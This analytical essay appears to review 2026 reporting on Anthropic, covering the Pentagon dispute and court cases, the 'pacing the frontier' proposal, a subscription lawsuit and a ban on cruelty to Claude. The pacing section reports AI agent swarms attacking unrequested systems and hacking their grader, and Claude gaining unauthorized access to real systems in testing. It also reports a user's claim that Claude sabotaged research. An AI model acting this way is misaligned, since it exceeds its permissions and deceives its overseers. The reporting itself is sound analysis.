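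OpenAI had also pointed to technical safeguards, such as classifiers and a rule that its models would run only in the cloud, not on drones. The source thought these would do little. A classifier can't determine whether a request to summarize an American's social media posts is a single inquiry or one of a million, or whether a human approved a target. The cloud rule wouldn't prevent mass surveillance, which needs the cloud anyway, and a model in the cloud could still do most of the work leading up to a strike.

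Kate Waters, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Field that the Pentagon had not asked for mass surveillance powers. She said the system could not be used on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, answered that such qualifying words were "not a complete prohibition". OpenAI also said its contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood, so that later changes couldn't loosen the limits. Field objected that governments can reinterpret a law without changing it, and that courts may take months to stop them.

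This is the best argued of Field's stories on the dispute, but its sourcing is uneven. She wrote early in the story that "sources" had told The Verge the Pentagon hadn't budged, but she relied on one unnamed person for nearly everything about the negotiations and safeguards. She didn't indicate whether that person worked for the government, Anthropic or another company, each of which would have had something to gain. Several of the critics of the deal she cited were social media users.

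Field's central claim doesn't depend on the source. OpenAI had published excerpts from the contract, and Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary in the Trump administration, confirmed that the agreement "flows from the touchstone of 'all lawful use'". He also described its terms as a compromise that Anthropic had rejected. How the Pentagon would use its freedom remains uncertain, and Field had no evidence that it had used OpenAI's models to spy on anyone.

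Altman soon proposed adding two sentences on domestic surveillance to OpenAI's deal, though The Verge noted that they still contained the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the Pentagon had agreed to adjust the wording after a public backlash, but that the two sides hadn't formally signed the new language. The change lends some support to Field's criticism, since the original wording evidently hadn't reassured people. On its page about the agreement, OpenAI maintained that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

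Later accounts support her source's description of where the talks broke down. *Anthropic makes last-ditch effort to salvage deal with Pentagon after blowup* (Hart, 2026) reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarized reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic that also described bulk data as the central issue.

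Even Michael largely agreed that the dispute was over data the government can legally buy. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he said that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business, but complained that Anthropic scraped the internet on a massive scale and wanted to stop the Pentagon from using purchased data. The two sides disagreed about whether analyzing such data with AI amounts to mass surveillance.

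### How firmly Anthropic held its position

Michael also accused Anthropic of leaking details of the talks for commercial advantage. He told Pirate Wires that the company wanted to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump. His evidence was that the leaks focused on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two most frightening subjects, although the negotiations had covered many others. He said that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of restrictions, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile strikes and bombings.

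Anthropic benefited from the publicity. Field reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store the day after the designation, and The Verge later described record daily signups in every country where Claude was available. This doesn't prove that the company leaked anything, and new app users don't replace military customers, some of whom were already abandoning Claude as a precaution. But the charge is hard to dismiss altogether because Field relied on unnamed sources. One person in the joint story explained Anthropic's position in much the same terms as the company did, and readers can't tell whether that person worked there.

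Anthropic disputed Michael's other accusations. He said that when he described a missile attack that would leave 90 seconds to respond, Anthropic suggested calling the company whenever the Pentagon needed an exception. Anthropic called this "patently false". It also denied questioning Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, about the Maduro raid outside routine technical discussions.

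Bloomberg's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) reported that Anthropic had entered a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms while it was negotiating over its red lines. Claude would have turned a commander's intentions into digital instructions and coordinated the fleet. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the proposal didn't involve Claude choosing targets, and a human could have monitored and stopped the system. Anthropic therefore saw no conflict with its red line. The Pentagon did not select the proposal.

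That is consistent by Anthropic's own definition, but the definition is narrow. A defense official had said the work would affect the "lethality" of the drones, and the last stage of the contest was to run from "launch to termination". Google was more cautious than Anthropic in this case, though its principles are less celebrated. It withdrew in February, after the Pentagon had selected its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

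Field didn't have the drone story, but her article on OpenAI, published the same day, warned readers against treating Amodei as a hero. She wrote that he was "not at all against lethal autonomous weapons sometime in the future" and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. In a later article, she described how the Pentagon had embraced autonomous weapons before the dispute. That history makes the word "today" in Amodei's objection important. If the obstacle is reliability, the better models that Anthropic is building will eventually remove it.

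Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the military's AI program, told GZERO Media (2026) that the dispute was partly performative on all sides but had exposed a real tension. That seems about right, since Anthropic had never promised to stay out of warfare. It kept its two limits under serious pressure and, as Hart reported, returned to negotiations within days.

### Mythos Preview and the White House

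In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. Field named Nvidia, Apple and JPMorgan Chase among the users, and discussed the model on the podcast Today, Explained. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, perhaps including some with no commitment to using them safely.

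Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* presents a case for viewing Glasswing as Anthropic's founding argument in practice, with a safety-focused lab reaching a dangerous capability first and using its lead to protect others. Limiting the release also meant turning away customers willing to pay for the model, at least temporarily. But Anthropic built the dangerous model itself, and its lead helps only if defenders can fix flaws before rivals catch up.

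The model also gave the government a reason to talk to Anthropic again, because officials who had called the company a danger to national security now wanted its help with security. The Verge cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was among roughly 40 organizations with access to Mythos and mostly used it to look for weaknesses in its own network. After Anthropic's representatives visited the White House to discuss the model, Trump told CNBC that a deal with the Pentagon was "possible". In her post on the interview, Field quoted his remark that the company was "shaping up".

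Her post recorded a change of tone but gave no terms for a deal, and it doesn't show that Trump had accepted the red lines. The tone more likely changed because Mythos was too useful to ignore, which would mean Anthropic's position improved because of its success in the race rather than its restraint. Relations soon worsened again. In June a US order barred foreign nationals from using a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled access to it shortly after its release, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*.

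### The court cases

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's ban. She wrote that the Pentagon's own records showed it had designated Anthropic because of its "hostile manner through the press", which Michael had complained about. She called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to pause the designation under the second law, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

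The final rulings split the same way. The California court set aside the first designation on August 27, and the appeals court upheld the second, two to one, on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's opinion in detail.

The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it no longer works as the buyer needs. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

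Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that manipulation, which the law lists alongside acts such as sabotage, covers deliberate deception, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labeled a threat.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. The appeals court's explanation reflects better on Anthropic's safety claim, because it means the company lost the work for keeping its limits rather than for publicizing them.

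On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare on November 20, said the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. According to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the case was still open in November and the second designation remained in force.

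## A call to slow AI, a subscriber lawsuit and new rules for Claude's users, June to November 2026

In September 2026 Field wrote *Is Big Tech's AI slowdown a safety pact or a cartel?*, about Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down together. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. Both readings in Field's headline are plausible. If the most capable models are becoming dangerous, a joint slowdown protects everyone. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may also be shortchanging their customers, and Anthropic would be slowing a race it was winning.

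### The plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work. The damage was minor, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

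He treated the problem as one that extended beyond OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that at the end of July, Anthropic had revealed that Claude gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during testing. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by early September.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, although it would be difficult to check that everyone complied.

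Under pacing as Amodei defined it, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in informative ways, so he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

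The phrase had already been used in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory. In this case, each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground, so they all keep going.

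Pressure also came from inside Anthropic. Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher there, announced his resignation in a post that drew 159 million views. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) described how a fear once confined to a small circle in the Bay Area had become a mainstream subject. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Field also wrote a feature that month on researchers who had warned about rogue AI for much longer.

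### The cartel charge

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions people pay for. According to Vanderpool, a Substack writer, the plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly to Amodei's essay. They also cite the July petition as an earlier stage of it.

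The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that they built their complaint from public statements. Praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to delaying a product. Evidence of private contacts might help the plaintiffs more. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that the companies had been privately discussing a new safety body, although competitors can set up such a body without agreeing to release fewer models.

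Good intentions may not be much of a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because it protected public safety. The Anthropic Institute had raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, and Felstead (2026) had warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

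Amodei knew this too, and wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan reported that he had mentioned an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A company planning an ordinary cartel would be unlikely to publish its plan and ask the government for permission, so the openness counts in Anthropic's favor. But a slowdown could be sincere, public and still profitable for the companies involved. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to persuade rivals, but it also means Anthropic would give up very little under the second step of his plan.

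Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pressed this point without relying on antitrust law. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected to letting the industry police itself and to giving Amodei in particular so much influence. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf worried about too little regulation, whereas David Sacks had complained in 2025 that Anthropic's talk of danger led to too much.

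Part of Karpf's objection is mistaken, since Amodei had called on governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company. The companies might still not support such laws once legislators wrote them. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. But his example was OpenAI's resistance to compulsory audits, and he gave none involving Anthropic.

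The public statements fit both of Field's readings, because a safety pact and a cartel would each begin with rivals announcing that they want to slow down. The companies' later actions are more informative.

### Evaluators, a delay and the stock market listing

Anthropic kept its first promise fairly quickly. On October 15 it announced that six people from METR had employee-like access, and it compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. This is a concession, because outsiders with that access can notice things the company would rather keep quiet. The arrangement doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular pace of development, however, and the company released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

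On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reported that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic may extend it in January.

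Six weeks is short compared with the year or two he had hoped to gain, and outsiders don't know the original schedule. Guarding the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Still, the delay doesn't fit the cartel reading well. Anthropic announced it as its own decision, and a company that waits while its rivals are free to continue risks losing ground to them, as in the prisoner's dilemma, though the risk is smaller for the company in the lead.

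Amodei (2026) made the announcement in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. He also defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argued that if a company succeeds while behaving responsibly, competitors will copy it to attract the same staff and customers. He wrote that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

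Amodei acknowledged a weakness in this strategy: it works best for the leading company, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He maintained that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The Pentagon dispute is one case that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei tends to assert, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, and it matters because Amodei's refusal to consider a full stop rests partly on his belief that companies can build AI safely.

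Some customers suspected other motives. In late November, software developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quoted Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus's reply that the company did not degrade answers about AI research when people used the model. But he confirmed that Anthropic had "limited some AI research skills in training" for Fable 5.2, giving the example of work on kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips.

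The question in Field's headline also applies here. Limiting those skills could slow recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had said he feared, but it could also hinder people building competing models. It would help to know whether Anthropic's own researchers use Claude with the same limits, because if they don't, the restriction mostly slows everyone else.

Some of Anthropic's staff apparently also had doubts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarized an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Employees of both companies feared that unreleased systems were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared more about winning. Some wanted all training of new models to stop. Because the report covers two companies and names nobody, it can't show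 how common this view is at Anthropic.

Anthropic's stock market listing earlier in November made restraint more expensive, because public shareholders now bear part of the cost when the company delays a model. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the slowdown pledges had unsettled some of the startups that buy AI from the two companies before the listing, though the pledges' effect on the share sales was unclear. If customers leave because of the slowdown, that would be better evidence of a sacrifice than anything in the two essays.

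### What Max subscribers paid for

Field's other September story about Anthropic's customers concerned the amount of usage the company promised Max subscribers. Anthropic sells a Pro subscription for $17 to $20 a month and two Max plans at $100 and $200, which it advertised as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, DC, sued in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, he argued that the Max plans provided far less than advertised and that users could hardly measure what they got.

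Field covered an expanded version of the complaint, filed on September 8, and Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* credited The Verge with the news. Her story, as carried by AInauten's *AI power users claim Anthropic duped them with subscriptions*, begins with Anthropic's statement that power users are key to its business. The company had favored them even when that meant cutting off popular applications such as OpenClaw. The lawsuit is more awkward because the people who felt misled were the customers Anthropic said it valued most.

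The dispute is about whether usage is counted per session or per week. Anthropic limits Claude use in each five-hour session and in each week. Max subscribers get five or 20 times as much usage as Pro subscribers per session, but not per week. The plaintiffs calculated that for one model, Sonnet 4, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times.

| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised usage | Weekly usage, as the plaintiffs calculate it | Price for one Pro plan's worth of weekly usage |
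|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5x | 3.5x | about $29 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20x | 6x | about $33 |

If these figures are right, a heavy user on the most expensive plan pays about two-thirds more than a Pro subscriber for the same amount of weekly use, although the advertised figure suggests they would pay half as much. Someone who uses every session fully on the $200 plan would also reach the weekly limit after 30 percent as many sessions as a Pro subscriber who does the same. Kahn found that one full session could use 15 percent of his weekly allowance, so the seventh would exhaust it.

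Anthropic asked the court to throw the case out as a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception". Law360 summarized its core argument in the headline *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Anthropic contended that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session. The sales page did have an asterisk after "more usage", and Anthropic disclosed on its website that weekly limits exist.

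Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled on November 6 that the case could continue. In his order (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*), he found the advertising "plausibly misleading" because people who pay by the month would reasonably expect five or 20 times more usage per month. The explanation that the figures applied per session was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

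Tse allowed claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to proceed, along with a consumer-law claim by a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith. He dismissed the claims under two other California laws, on unfair business practices and false advertising, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits partway through a billing period. Kahn's consumer-law claim failed because he hadn't shown that he used Claude for personal purposes. The plaintiffs may revise the claims they lost.

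At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Anthropic has not lost the case, and no court has tested the figures of 3.5 and six. But nobody disputes the more important facts, that Anthropic put the larger number on the sales page and left the explanation two links away. Field had criticized a similar choice in 2025, in the design of the company's pop-up about training on users' chats. The two examples suggest that Anthropic's candor about catastrophic risks doesn't always extend to its sales pages, though they reveal little about how it handles dangerous models. The company renamed the Max plans about a week before the ruling.

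### The ban on cruelty to Claude

On October 8 Field was the first to report that Anthropic was changing its usage policy to forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban took effect on November 12. Goa (2026) quoted the company's announcement in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. The announcement is much milder than the headlines about it. Anthropic said the rule was "meant to apply only in extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Users may still swear at Claude in frustration, argue with it, write dark fiction and test how it behaves.

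The main means of enforcement was already more than a year old. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation as a last resort, after refusing and trying to change the subject. Emma Roth, not Field, covered the change for The Verge in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*, and reported Anthropic's explanation that such conversations made Claude show "apparent distress". Claude is not supposed to end a chat if the user seems likely to hurt themselves or someone else. Anthropic has published no figures on how often it ends chats, so outsiders can't tell how many people the new rule affects. Repeated cruelty could also lead to account restrictions, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a post on the technology forum Slashdot.

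The rule concerns what Anthropic calls model welfare, the question of whether an AI model has interests that matter morally. CubicleZombie wrote that Anthropic acknowledges it has no evidence Claude can suffer, but argues that uncertainty is reason enough for caution. The argument depends on the rule being only a small burden on users. If there is even a small chance that Claude can suffer, preventing pointless cruelty might do some good, and users lose nothing they have a good reason to want.

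Many people found this ridiculous. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* made fun of a company outraged by "a chatbot typing 'Ow'". A more serious objection is that a model that has learned from human writing will produce expressions of pain whether or not it feels anything, so its apparent distress is poor evidence of suffering. Goa noted that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. But rejecting it outright takes more confidence than Anthropic's position, because even a small probability that AI is conscious is enough to justify precaution.

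Anthropic's estimates of that probability are shaky. Goa reported that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious, and that Kyle Fish, a researcher, had estimated 15 percent in 2025. The model's own answer is weak evidence because Anthropic's training influences how Claude describes itself. That training uses a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which Amodei described, in an essay covered by SiliconANGLE (2026), as principles "that the model reads and keeps in mind" during every training task.

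Research on what happens inside the model could be more useful. In July, Anthropic published a paper proposing that Claude has an internal "workspace" somewhat like the one in global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared space. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Paper About Claude’s Mental ‘Workspace.’ Don’t Read It Uncritically*, thought the company had been too quick to hint at consciousness. The resemblance matters only if the theory is right about humans and the same structure would have the same effect in software, and neither is established.

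Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for suspicion, since a product that might be conscious sounds impressive. The cruelty rule is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's sincerity because it requires little of the company. It restrains a few users, and its exception for testing and research leaves room for Anthropic's own experiments on Claude. A welfare rule that stopped Anthropic from doing something profitable would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

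Most of the attention went to the ban on cruelty, but other parts of the update probably affect more people. Anthropic also tightened its rules on software for weapons, surveillance, political propaganda and hardware controlled by AI. Weapons and surveillance were also the subjects of the red lines in the Pentagon dispute, but the new rules apply to Anthropic's customers in general. Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, presented the stricter election policy as preparation for the US midterms. If the policy took effect with the rest of the update on November 12, it started nine days after the vote.
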